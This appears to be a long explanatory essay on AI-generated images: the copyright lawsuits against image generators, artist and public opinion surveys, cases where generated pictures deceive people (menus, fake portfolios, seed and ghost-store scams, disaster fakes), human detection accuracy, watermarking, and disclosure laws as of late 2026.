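*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the oldest of these lawsuits. Three artists filed it in California in January 2023, and it now targets Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original claims in October 2023 but let the artists rewrite them. In August 2024 he allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the decision wasn't a finding that anyone had broken the law. In September 2026 Orrick postponed the next major hearing to 29 September 2027, adding, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." That hearing will address whether to decide the case without a trial and whether the artists can represent a larger class. There is still no trial date,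 according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

*Getty Images v. Stability AI* is the only one of the three cases to have reached judgment, but the court did not decide the main question. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial in London because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about copied outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that had produced them. Getty's remaining argument was more technical. It argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

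Smith accepted part of this argument in November 2025. Stability AI said that the law covered only physical objects, but she held that an electronic copy in cloud storage could count as an infringing copy. In an earlier case about computer games, however, a judge had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026) explains that Stable Diffusion's weights never held Getty's pictures, so they were not infringing copies and Getty lost this claim. Getty did win on its watermarks, but Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the trade mark infringement as limited and in the past.

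Smith then gave Getty permission to appeal on copyright but refused Stability AI permission on trade marks, according to Popple and Acton (2026). Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty argues on appeal that an "infringing copy" needn't contain an actual copy. Getty has also said it will use Smith's findings of fact in its American lawsuit against Stability AI, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*. That lawsuit can address the training directly.

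The film studios' case against Midjourney may produce the clearest evidence. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios object to both the training and the generated pictures of their characters. In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers all the image data it used for versions 4 to 8. A named person must also swear that nothing has been left out, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

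Midjourney has asked the court to reject the claim that it is responsible for its users' infringement, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about internet providers. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that the decision doesn't protect a company that deliberately promotes infringement. Midjourney's motion was still pending in mid-October. Grant's *Midjourney strikes back* (2026) reports that Midjourney also wants the studios to disclose their own use of AI.

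Courts have ruled both ways in cases about text. In 2025 two federal judges in California accepted fair use defences for training chatbots on books, although one of them ruled that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). Ross's service competed directly with the source of its training data, and illustrators say image generators do the same. But Ross's product was a search tool for lawyers, and a court could easily treat a program that draws new pictures differently.

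### What artists say

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Of those who answered, 99% disliked generative AI (92% strongly) and 88% never used image generators in their work. Four in five believed they were competing with generative AI, and 54% said it had reduced their income.

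The 99% is hard to generalise because of how the researchers recruited these artists. They found 35 through flyers at a convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came from posts on Bluesky, Instagram, Discord and similar sites, which the first author, an illustrator, asked artists in his own network to share. These volunteers had to prove that they were professionals, for instance with a portfolio, which is good evidence that they were real artists. But artists who quietly use Midjourney had little reason to fill in an unpaid survey about AI's effect on their workplace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have attracted people with stronger and more negative views.

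An earlier survey found artists much more divided. Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024), in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, surveyed 459 self-identified artists, some from a commercial survey panel. About 62% agreed that AI models threaten art workers, but 45% called the models a positive development, and 22% agreed with both statements. Opinion may have hardened between the surveys, but the samples are too different to show this.

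Lovato and colleagues also asked artists about training data, and about 80% wanted developers to disclose in detail which works they use. Half said they didn't need payment themselves but cared about who profits. The most popular answer on compensation was that for-profit companies shouldn't profit from their art, so a small payment from an AI company might not have satisfied many of these artists.

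### What people think when they learn how it works

In Scientific American, Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology of art at ETH Zurich, describes three experiments with 100 participants each. In the first, people looked at 40 landscapes and portraits that DALL-E 3 had made in the manner of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half also read a short text explaining that the program learns from a large set of art images and descriptions, which can include the artist's name. Those who read it found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when someone earned money or acclaim from them. They liked the look of the pictures just as much.

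In the second experiment, Bara's team told people that some of the pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised. This didn't make the pictures more acceptable to participants who knew how AI art is made. The third experiment tested quick, automatic reactions in people who hadn't been told how AI art is made. They showed no strong tendency to link either AI art or human art with "good" or "bad".

Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. The experiments support a narrower claim, because they didn't follow participants over time and the first compared only two groups of about 50 people. The text participants read didn't mention consent or payment. They may have inferred that the artists hadn't agreed, or the artists' names alone may have made them uneasy. The effect might well have been larger if the text had described the scraping openly, and it might have disappeared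 if the text had described a fully licensed dataset.

### Whether a wrong to artists defrauds the users

One view is that training on copied work doesn't make an image generator a scam, because customers still get the pictures they paid for. Fraud requires a false statement, and silence about where training data came from usually isn't one. Stability AI also disclosed its source, naming the LAION-5B dataset when it released Stable Diffusion. On this view, a photographer whose work was copied has a complaint against the company, but the customer doesn't.

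The other answer is that people pay partly for where a product comes from. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle has a complaint against the seller even if it rides perfectly. One illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey tried Midjourney and another generator, NightCafe, while both were in development, and stopped after learning that the tools used art without the artists' permission. The illustrator would have refused to use them had they known this from the start. Bara's first experiment suggests that such facts matter to other people too, though participants weren't asked whether they would cancel a subscription.

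The first answer is right about fraud in the strict sense, unless the seller lied. The illustrator may have felt deceived, but there is no sign that either company promised licensed training data. A company that won subscribers by falsely advertising "trained only on licensed art" would cheat its users as well as the artists. Users would find such a lie very hard to detect, since even the studios needed a lawsuit and a court order to get Midjourney's training data.

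## When a generated image deceives the person who sees it

An image deceives someone when it causes a false belief about something that matters to that person. A realistic picture of a dragon on the roof of Cardiff Castle rarely deceives anyone, because almost nobody believes the dragon is real. A generated picture of a brick wall above a blog post about mortgages rarely does either, because although many readers will assume it is a photograph, few would mind learning that it isn't.

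This definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A grandmother who shares a fake flood photograph in good faith hasn't lied, but the friends who believe it are still deceived. Deception is therefore broader than fraud, which also requires a knowing or reckless falsehood and a loss.

Fiction falls outside the definition because the audience knows it is fiction. Ordinary retouching usually does too. A wedding photographer who removes a spot from the groom's chin doesn't mislead the guests about anything that matters, but the same edit in an advertisement for acne cream would be deceptive.

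Not disclosing that an image was generated is harder to classify. A café that prints a generated cartoon hedgehog on its loyalty card hasn't misled its customers about the coffee. But in settings such as a news report, a photographer's portfolio or a shop listing, people take a realistic picture as a record of something that existed, so not disclosing can deceive them. Some people also care about the tool itself, like the illustrator who gave up Midjourney after learning how its makers trained it, and the use of a generator might matter to them even for the hedgehog.

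### The menu and the mashed potatoes

In late August 2026, Adaeze Onejeme, who works in advertising sales, visited a night market in Hollywood where many stalls had AI-generated pictures on their menus. KSL's *Appalling AI menu pictures keep going viral*, a CNN report from that September, quotes her complaint that "you don't even know what you're going to get". She bought fries and lemonade from stalls that advertised their food without such pictures.

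An AI-generated picture of food can mislead diners about how big the portion is or what is in it. The stall gains a cheap picture and perhaps a sale. A diner who gets something worse loses a few dollars, and a neighbouring stall that photographed its real, duller-looking fries loses a customer. But Onejeme noticed that the pictures were AI-generated, so they didn't deceive her, and the stalls using them lost her business. The same is probably true of most people who saw the deli's shrimp scampi picture, photographed by the reporter Sam Biddle, who compared its circular creatures to monsters from H. P. Lovecraft. Menus go viral because they look wrong. A convincing picture of a sandwich that the kitchen can't make would mislead more people and attract much less attention, so the viral examples are a poor guide to how often diners are misled.

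AI-generated pictures of food can be convincing. In a University of Oxford experiment (2024), 297 participants rated real and generated pictures of food, and the generated ones looked tastier to people who didn't know their origin.

Defenders of AI menus reply that food photography was always fake. gen-ai.news' *Apparently 'Photography Is All Fake Anyway'* (2026) describes such an argument under a restaurant's Facebook post, and accepts that food stylists have used motor oil as syrup and a blowtorch to colour raw meat. Customers more or less know this. An essay in The Japan Times (2024) notes that nobody is duped by the perfect burger above a fast-food counter. The food photographer Eric Wolfinger told Gazetteer SF that diners accept "some degree of dissonance" between photo and plate, and that this is why he has a career.

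American law partly supports the reply. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a commercial in which a shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper enough to shave it. The "sandpaper" was really plexiglass with sand on it. The court ruled the commercial deceptive because the advertiser presented the trick as proof of what the cream could do. It distinguished this from filming mashed potatoes in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights, because that prop isn't offered as proof of anything. Sataua (2026), in *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades*, asked the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet how the distinction applies to AI menus. Tushnet said a picture showing the general kind of thing a customer will get probably isn't deceptive, but could be if a reasonable customer would read it as a claim about the food's composition or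 quality.

By this standard, it doesn't matter whether a picture was generated or photographed. A café can acceptably use a generated picture of a salmon bagel if it sells a bagel much like it, but not a real photograph of a bagel with twice the usual salmon. The reply therefore answers the complaint that a menu picture is generated, but it doesn't excuse a picture that misrepresents the food.

Generated pictures are even more likely than styled photographs to misrepresent a dish. A stylist normally starts with the dish or its ingredients, while a generator can add an ingredient the kitchen has never bought, and a busy owner may not check. 404 Media's *Ghost Kitchens Are Advertising AI-Generated Food on DoorDash and Grubhub* found dozens of delivery-only restaurants using pictures of food that doesn't exist. Grubhub responded that its policies don't allow AI-generated images, according to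 DIYPhotography's *The photos that you see on food delivery apps are probably AI*.

Carelessness explains at least some of these pictures. The owners of Grind & Unwind in San Francisco put AI-generated pictures of food on a temporary menu while opening their first restaurant and looking after three children under five. Reddit commenters compared the focaccia to a loofah. Calling this a scam would be harsh, and customers who disliked the pictures could walk past.

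### Photographers who weren't there

A portfolio implies more than a menu does, because clients and followers take it as evidence that the photographer was at the scene. In November 2026 a photographer accused a colleague of presenting generated scenes of Whitehaven, a harbour town in north-west England, as photographs. gen-ai.news' *Photographer Exposes AI-Generated Images in Another Photographer’s Portfolio* (2026) treats the accusation as an allegation, which it remains. If it is true, the accused photographer could win commissions with generated images, which would harm clients and rivals who took real photographs.

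An older case is clearer because the man involved confessed. Jos Avery gained a following on Instagram with black-and-white portraits of striking faces, which he had generated with Midjourney. *Viral "Photographer" Reveals His Images Were AI-Generated* (Nayyar, 2023) reports that he had told his followers he took them with a Nikon D810. That false statement was worse than not mentioning Midjourney. *Popular Instagram Photographer Revealed as AI Fraud* (PetaPixel, 2023) adds that Avery generated about 14,000 images for nearly 180 posts and edited the chosen ones in Lightroom and Photoshop. He argued that this effort made him an artist. It may well have, but his followers still falsely believed that the people in the portraits existed.

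Suspicion also hurts photographers who have done nothing wrong. On the same day, people called two sets of Randy Dible's genuine pictures fake, one of surfing and one of flamingos. PetaPixel's *Photographer Has Two Sets of Photos Falsely Accused of Being Fake* (2026) reports that he took a television reporter to the place where he shot the surfing pictures to prove they were real, and the flamingos happened to turn up too. His accusers wrongly believed that real events were invented, even though no generated image had deceived them.

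### Seeds for flowers that don't exist

Online sellers use generated pictures to sell seeds for flowers shaped like birds, butterflies and cats' heads. The buyer believes the plant exists and the packet contains its seeds. Malwarebytes' *Scammers are using AI to sell impossible flowers* (2026) found a seller in Shenzhen offering cat-face seeds for about $5.75. One video promoting an invented flower had more than 3.3 million views when Snopes checked it.

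The money lost on one packet is small, but the gardener also loses the weeks spent growing the seeds. *Buyer Beware Reaches the Plant World* (UF/IFAS, 2026) describes a client of the University of Florida's agricultural advice service who bought seeds for a hosta with deep blue leaves and raised them with care. Few germinated, and those that did were purslane, a common annual. Real "blue" hostas are green with a slight bluish tinge. The article itself opens with a generated image of a daisy with red, white and blue petals, but the caption names the tool and gives the prompt, and the university isn't selling the seeds.

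Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions' *Fighting a new invasive species* (2025) points out that the seller will have vanished by the time the plant blooms. Image generators didn't create this fraud, since it also reports that impossible flowers have been on sale on eBay, Etsy and Amazon for over a decade, often with thousands of recorded sales. 404 Media's *Scammers Sell Seeds for Exotic AI-Generated Flowers That Don’t Exist* agrees that the fraud is older than the tools, but says they have made it more widespread. Swindlers once had to make fake flowers by editing photographs in Photoshop, but can now generate a whole catalogue of them from typed prompts.

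The same trick works with household goods. Bellingcat's *Don’t Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* (2025) describes shoppers who ordered coffee mugs that looked carved from amethyst and rose quartz, and found out when their orders arrived that the mugs in the pictures weren't real.

### Shops with invented owners

A "ghost store" is an online shop that pretends to be a local boutique. Its website might show an elderly couple outside their shop in Byron Bay, an Australian seaside town, and say they are retiring and selling everything at a discount. In one case described by the trade magazine Jeweller, neither the couple nor the shop existed. The goods usually come from an overseas warehouse, and customers report paying inflated prices for cheap, mass-produced clothes.

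Shoppers falsely believe that the business is local, that it is closing, that the clothes are good, and that their money will help two particular people. The invented owners make the last belief easier to create. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, says such shops prey on customers' empathy, and lists generated pictures of the owners or staff among the warning signs. It estimated in July 2025 that it had received at least 360 reports about 60 retailers since the start of the year. Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, warns of the same trick in *Buyer beware*.

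These figures count complaints about shops, and the regulator didn't say how many of the shops used generated pictures. Many of the shops' other methods, such as fake reviews, invented addresses and permanent closing-down sales, don't need AI. But the losses are larger than for seeds. One customer told Consumer NZ that she lost $190 on two unwearable dresses. The shops also damage the reputations of genuine boutiques with similar names.

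Getting the money back is difficult. In *Misleading 'ghost stores' haunting Australian consumers*, Wong quotes consumer lawyer Stephen Nowicki as saying there is "very little you can do" against a shop overseas. Banks can reverse payments in an outright scam, but here the buyer did receive a dress, and it can be hard to prove that it is poor quality rather than a bargain.

A ghost store can meet all five conditions of fraud set out earlier, but its operator commits the fraud, not the company whose generator produced the image of the couple. That company shares moral responsibility if it knows about such uses and does little to prevent them.

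### Disasters and the news

After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in September 2024, a picture of a crying girl holding a puppy in a boat spread. The girl didn't exist. Amy Kremer, a Republican activist who had shared the picture, said it didn't matter where it came from, because it represented real people's suffering.

Kremer had a point about the suffering, since the storm killed more than 200 people. But many viewers believed that this child was in danger, and some may have formed opinions about the rescue effort because of it. People who share such a picture gain attention or support for a political argument, while the people harmed are harder to identify. A viewer may suffer only a moment of distress, but survivors may find that people who were fooled once are slower to believe their real photographs.

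Fake pictures can also interfere with emergency work. After Hurricane Idalia in 2023, a set of generated storm pictures drew 23 million views and 181,000 shares on Facebook. In PetaPixel's *TV Station Calls Out Fake AI Images of Hurricane Idalia* (2023), the meteorologist Amy Freeze warned that fakes make the US National Weather Service's job harder because it uses social media to gather storm reports. The danger is plausible, though Freeze didn't cite a particular rescue or forecast that went wrong.

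Fakes also follow smaller events. When two police officers died in a crash near Middlesbrough in August 2026, people shared generated portraits that supposedly showed them, according to Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026). Readers who wanted to pay their respects saw the faces of people who never existed, which is a small harm to most readers but a considerable one to the officers' families. Two weeks later, Full Fact's *Fake images of Portsmouth small boats protest circulate online* (2026) reported that people were sharing generated images alongside claims about anti-migrant protesters.

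### How Facebook pages use generated pictures

Single cases don't show how people use such pictures in bulk. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 generated images. They found some of these pages by searching for captions that kept recurring, such as "Made it with my own hands". They then sorted the pages into three groups:

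- Spam pages posted low-effort material very often, and either lured people to outside websites or had suspicious follower growth.
- Scam pages stole or bought control of existing pages, lied about their identity, or sold fake products.
- Other creators posted many generated pictures without saying so, but showed no clear evidence of manipulation.

The pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681. Houses and cabins were the most common theme, on 43 pages, followed by children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. One picture of a kitchen received 40 million views and 1.9 million reactions, making it one of Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. A picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, received 209,000 reactions.

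Some page owners had taken over other people's audiences. A touring rock band's page had about 9,400 followers until December 2023, when its name changed to "Life Nature" and it began posting generated pictures. It gained more than 300,000 followers in a week. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked the page. Fifty of the 125 pages had changed names, often from one about a completely different subject.

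The spam pages mostly made money by posting a link in the first comment to a website full of advertisements, so a viewer who clicked lost only some time. The scam pages could do more damage because their operators sometimes replied to trusting commenters to ask for personal details or sell them things that didn't exist.

Facebook's recommendation system helped these pictures spread. Posts from sources that users didn't follow rose from 8% of what people saw in their feeds in 2021 to 24% in late 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the system promoted generated pictures because they drew reactions, but they couldn't examine how it worked.

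The study is strong evidence that the practice existed and reached a huge audience. It doesn't show what share of Facebook pages behaved this way, because the researchers looked specifically for pages that did. Its evidence of deception is also indirect. Many commenters congratulated generated children on generated paintings, which suggests they thought the children were real, but some comments may have come from fake accounts, and people who doubted a picture may have scrolled past without commenting. Probably few of the 209,000 people who reacted to the crab thought it was real.

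*AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) checked almost 15 million Twitter profile pictures and found 7,723 with generated faces, or about one in 1,900. Those accounts tended to have fewer followers than others, and Twitter suspended them more often. Generated pictures can therefore be rare across a platform and still dominate parts of it. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025) analysed 5,660 Reddit posts to see how image features help generated and manipulated content spread. It measures how far posts spread more than whether people believed them, because it leaves readers' comments and trust to future research.

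### How well people can tell

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) tested whether 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 could tell real portraits from ones generated by ChatGPT's GPT-4o generator and Google's Imagen 3. Participants judged 20 portraits each and were right 85.2% of the time on average. People on computers did slightly better than people on phones.

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users tried to tell real photographs from Midjourney pictures, 20 at a time, over 233 sessions. They averaged 54% correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

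The main reason for the difference is probably the choice of pictures. Pavão collected difficult cases, while the other researchers had the generators make counterparts of existing portraits, without picking out the most convincing. A swindler also chooses the most convincing images available. Avery made roughly 85 images for every one he used. The 85% figure may therefore be a fair estimate for ordinary portraits but far too high for a picture selected to deceive.

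It may also be out of date, because the portraits came from generators available in July 2025, before Google's Nano Banana Pro and all of OpenAI's numbered Images releases of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the images four generators produced from one prompt for a university presentation, from DALL-E 2 in 2022 to Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, and the pictures become much more realistic. When a clue such as a misspelled sign or a waxy cheek disappears between versions, viewers lose some accuracy. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* acknowledges that people may also get better with practice, so accuracy needn't fall as fast as the pictures improve. But generators could still easily improve faster than viewers do, because many viewers never learn which pictures fooled them.

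Test conditions flatter people in another way. Participants know that some of the pictures are fake, and in this test half of them were. A person scrolling through holiday photographs isn't looking for fakes, and most of what they see may be genuine. If p is the share of pictures that are generated and a is the viewer's accuracy on both kinds, then the share of the viewer's accusations that are correct is

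correct accusations = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − a))

If a viewer judges 85% of both real and generated pictures correctly, and half the pictures are generated, then 85% of the viewer's accusations are correct. If only one picture in 100 is generated, then out of 10,000 pictures the viewer catches 85 of the 100 fakes but also accuses 1,485 real ones, so about 95% of the accusations are wrong. Real viewers are probably more cautious when they expect few fakes, but this helps explain how someone like Dible can be accused twice in a day by people who are quite good at spotting AI.

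People's confidence in their ability to spot generated images only partly predicts their accuracy. In the portrait experiment, people who rated themselves as good at detection tended to score higher. But *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a review of earlier research, cites a 2023 study that found a pronounced gap between people's perceived and actual ability. It also cites a large cross-country study from 2024 in which participants often did no better than chance. In the AI Art Turing Test, a 50-picture quiz, people make the same judgement about art.

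Software can now help people detect generated images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 AI models that can read images on the same portraits. In June 2026 the best of them matched people in their twenties and thirties, the strongest human group, and newer models added about four weeks later did better. However, the models' confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct answer than people's confidence was, so a shopper who asks a chatbot about a suspicious photograph could get a confident wrong answer.

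### Labels, metadata and watermarks

The alternative to spotting fakes by eye is to mark generated pictures when they are made. There are three common ways to do it.

A visible label works only if the person posting the picture is honest or the platform can detect that AI made it. Most of the images in DiResta and Goldstein's study had no label. Platforms can also label the wrong pictures. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" on real photographs that photographers had made minor edits to with AI tools, and it changed the wording to "AI info" after they complained. Even a correct label may not be enough. Libby O'Neill, an advertising lawyer, told Sataua that disclosing how a menu picture was made doesn't correct a false impression of the food.

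Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the generator writes a record of what made the file and computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the picture changes. It then signs both with a secret key. Anyone with suitable software can recompute the hash and check the signature, so a forger can't attach the record to another picture without being detected. Removing the record is much easier, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many websites strip metadata when people upload a picture.

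An image generator adds an invisible watermark by very slightly changing many colour values in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. Unlike metadata, the pattern can survive a screenshot, mild compression or some cropping. Heavy editing may destroy it. Running the picture through another diffusion model may also destroy it, because that model redraws the fine detail where the watermark was. People who run an open model such as Stable Diffusion at home can delete the code that adds the mark.

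A detected mark is good evidence that a picture came from a particular generator, but not finding one is very weak evidence that the picture is real, because it may have come from a generator that doesn't add marks.

### Disclosure duties in December 2026

China has the most extensive rules. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require services to put visible labels on generated pictures that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Social platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn viewers about suspected AI content. The measures also ban removing or forging labels. Users can ask for a picture without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a record for at least six months.

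Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, companies that provide image generators must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Lawmakers agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. Businesses and other professional users must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deepfakes that are obviously art or satire need only a discreet notice, and private individuals are exempt from the disclosure rule.

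The word "existing" could matter a great deal. A fake photograph of a flood in a real town is clearly covered, but a seller might argue that a picture of a cat-faced flower or an invented shopkeeper is not a deepfake, because it resembles no existing plant or person. Ordinary consumer law would still forbid using such pictures to mislead customers.

The United States has no general federal duty to label generated pictures, and state laws vary. California's AI Transparency Act requires generators with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment set its starting date as 2 August 2026. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose any synthetic performers (generated people who look real) that they know are in their advertisements. This rule might well cover the retiring couple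 from Byron Bay if their advertisement ran in New York. Many states also restrict deceptive AI pictures in election campaigns.

These laws are easiest to enforce against large companies with something to lose. The operator of a ghost store already breaks older laws against false advertising, and can close the website and reopen it under the name of another suburb. So the ACCC also wrote to Meta, which carries many of the advertisements, and to Shopify, which hosts many of the shops. California's amendment also targets platforms. From 1 January 2027, it requires large platforms to show users the origin data attached to a picture, unless someone has removed it.

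## What people say about AI images in surveys

The charge that nobody wants AI images is partly a claim about people's preferences, which pollsters have asked about many times, mostly in the United States. They rarely find much enthusiasm, but the share of people who object ranges from under a quarter to nearly four-fifths, depending heavily on the question.

### A painting you really like

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,023 US adults to imagine seeing a painting they really like and later finding out that AI had made it. They could answer that they would like the painting more, like it less, or not change their views. Pew's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports that 49% would like it less and 48% wouldn't change their views. Pew recruits respondents by randomly sampling home addresses, so these figures are among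 the best available for the American public as a whole.

A critic could report the result as "half of Americans reject AI art", while a company that sells an image generator could report it as "half of Americans don't care". The margin of error for a sample this large is about 1.5 percentage points, so the poll can't show which group is larger.

Both headlines overstate the result. One person might lower their rating of the painting from 9 out of 10 to 8 on learning about the AI, while another might lower it from 9 to 1. Pew would count both among the 49%, although only the second has rejected the painting. A person whose opinion of the painting wouldn't change might still refuse to buy it, or object to how the generator's makers got their training data, which the question doesn't mention.

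About half of Americans say that learning AI made a painting they like wouldn't change their opinion of it, and nearly everyone else says they would like it less. Together these two answers account for 97% of respondents. The other 3% or so would like the painting more or didn't answer.

The painting ranked fourth for negative reactions among the seven situations Pew asked about. Of those surveyed, 71% would think less of a political candidate who had used AI to help write a speech, 56% would like an informative news article less, and 38% would like a song less. Reactions to the painting also varied by age, race and ethnicity. Among adults under 30, 66% would like it less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. So would 54% of White adults, 49% of Asian adults, 40% of Hispanic adults and 34% of Black adults.

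### Advertisements

In a 2026 survey of Americans' views on business by Bentley University and the polling company Gallup, 49% of respondents had a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements, 19% had a positive view and 32% were neutral (Gallup, *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising*). Negative views were more common among Democrats (59%) than Republicans (36%).

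The answers changed when Gallup asked about particular uses. Three-quarters of respondents accepted using AI to help with brainstorming or early drafts if the business clearly disclosed it. A smaller majority, 53%, accepted AI for the final text, images or videos. But 62% found it unacceptable to create people or voices with AI, even with disclosure.

Since 75% and 49% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have both disliked AI in advertising and accepted it for drafts. Many people who answer a poll about AI negatively would therefore tolerate some uses of it. The 53% is harder to interpret because the question combined text, images and videos. Someone who doesn't mind an AI-written slogan but dislikes AI pictures couldn't say so.

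### Humans or AI

Ipsos, another polling company, has tracked whether Americans prefer people or AI to make various kinds of content. In July 2025 it asked 1,085 US adults online how much they would prefer "human-driven content or AI-driven content". *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* reports that about three in four preferred humans for news and entertainment, and two in three for marketing and art.

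It is unclear whether this preference is growing. Ipsos found little change in the couple of years it had been asking, but EMARKETER's *Humans still win the content race*, which uses the same Ipsos data, reports an increase since 2023, particularly for films. The question also leaves out price, so a café owner could prefer a human illustrator and still make the menu with a $20 AI subscription.

Deni Ellis Béchard, a novelist and journalist, and Gabriel Kreiman, a professor at Harvard Medical School, asked 150 Americans to name their favourite work of art and then say how they would feel if they discovered that AI had created it with no human involvement. *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* reports that more than 62% would like the work less, 32% would feel the same and nearly 5% would like it more.

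This result is more negative than Pew's, but the two are hard to compare. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight points. Their favourites included *Hamilton*, *Gilmore Girls* and *The Catcher in the Rye* as well as paintings. A person who has loved a novel since school would probably mind such a discovery more than someone who has only imagined a nice painting.

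Béchard and Kreiman also asked whether people who use AI to make art should count as artists. The most common answer, at 42%, was yes, but only if the person gives the AI significant guidance. Another 31% said no, and 13% gave an unqualified yes. As in Gallup's finding on drafts, people were more accepting when a human did much of the work.

### Outside the United States

The polling company YouGov surveyed 9,869 adults in seven countries in February and March 2026 for Meltwater's *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). Of these adults, 38% said they were comfortable with the use of generative AI to create images, and 52% said they were not. They were about equally comfortable with AI-generated articles, and less comfortable with AI-generated video and audio.

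Britain (29%) and the United States (31%) had the smallest shares of people comfortable with AI images, while Australia and Singapore had the largest. People in Singapore use AI more than people in almost any other country, and 55% were excited about a future with more generative AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 23% in Britain. High use and a favorable opinion of AI can therefore go together, though the survey doesn't show which leads to the other. In Germany 56% were excited, yet people there were among the least comfortable with AI video and audio.

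The 38% is an average of respondents that isn't weighted by country population, so Singapore, with about six million people, affects it roughly as much as the United States does. Weighting it would probably bring it closer to the American figure.

YouGov also asked people to choose their concerns about AI-generated content from a list. Fake news or scams came first, at 73%. The survey also found that 58% worried that AI may reuse people's work without proper credit, 57% worried about jobs for writers, artists and other creators, and 43% worried that the content may lack creativity or a human perspective. The question covered video and sound as well as images, but the answers suggest that the public worries more about deception and the treatment of artists than about a lack of creativity.

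In a separate British poll, YouGov asked what counts as art. A quarter of respondents said images from tools such as DALL-E or Midjourney are art, and 60% said they are not. Memes scored about the same, at 23%, and cooking scored much higher.

### How the wording changes the answer

Surveys disagree most sharply about how young people view AI in advertisements. In Gallup's survey, 66% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements. But EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports a spring 2025 survey in which 49.5% of Gen Z (now in their teens and twenties) said that discovering AI's role made them like an advertisement more. So did 57.3% of millennials (roughly in their thirties and early forties). Fewer than 25% of adults overall said it made them like the advertisement less.

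A third survey falls between the two. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, and the research firm Sonata Insights surveyed American consumers from October 2025 to January 2026. According to EMARKETER's *AI ads win over millennials, but Gen Z still isn't convinced*, 39% of Gen Z respondents viewed AI-generated advertisements negatively.

| Survey | Young people | What they judged | Result |
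| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMARKETER, spring 2025 | Gen Z, apparently those who had noticed AI advertisements | How knowing that AI made an advertisement affects them | 49.5% like it more |
| Interactive Advertising Bureau and Sonata Insights, 2025–26 | 150 people aged 16 to 27 | AI-generated advertisements | 39% negative |
| Gallup, 2026 | Adults aged 18 to 29 | Businesses' use of AI to create advertisements | 66% negative |

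The same person could honestly give both the first answer and the last. A student might enjoy a funny AI advertisement, and be more impressed after learning how the company made it, but still disapprove of companies that use AI instead of paying illustrators. EMARKETER's question focuses on the advertisement, while Gallup's focuses on how businesses behave.

Wording may explain only part of the difference. Opinion could have soured in the year or so between the surveys, and people who notice AI advertisements may differ from other people. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to randomly split one sample and ask each half a different question.

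In YouGov's seven-country survey, 42% of people in Britain said they would trust a brand less if they knew its content was AI-generated. Four months later, in July 2026, YouGov polled 2,012 British adults and found that 78% would trust a brand less if it used AI-generated actors. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in four months, and the two questions were different. The earlier one let hesitant people answer "it does not change my level of trust" or "it depends on how the AI is used". The later one asked about invented people, the use of AI that Americans most disliked in Gallup's survey.

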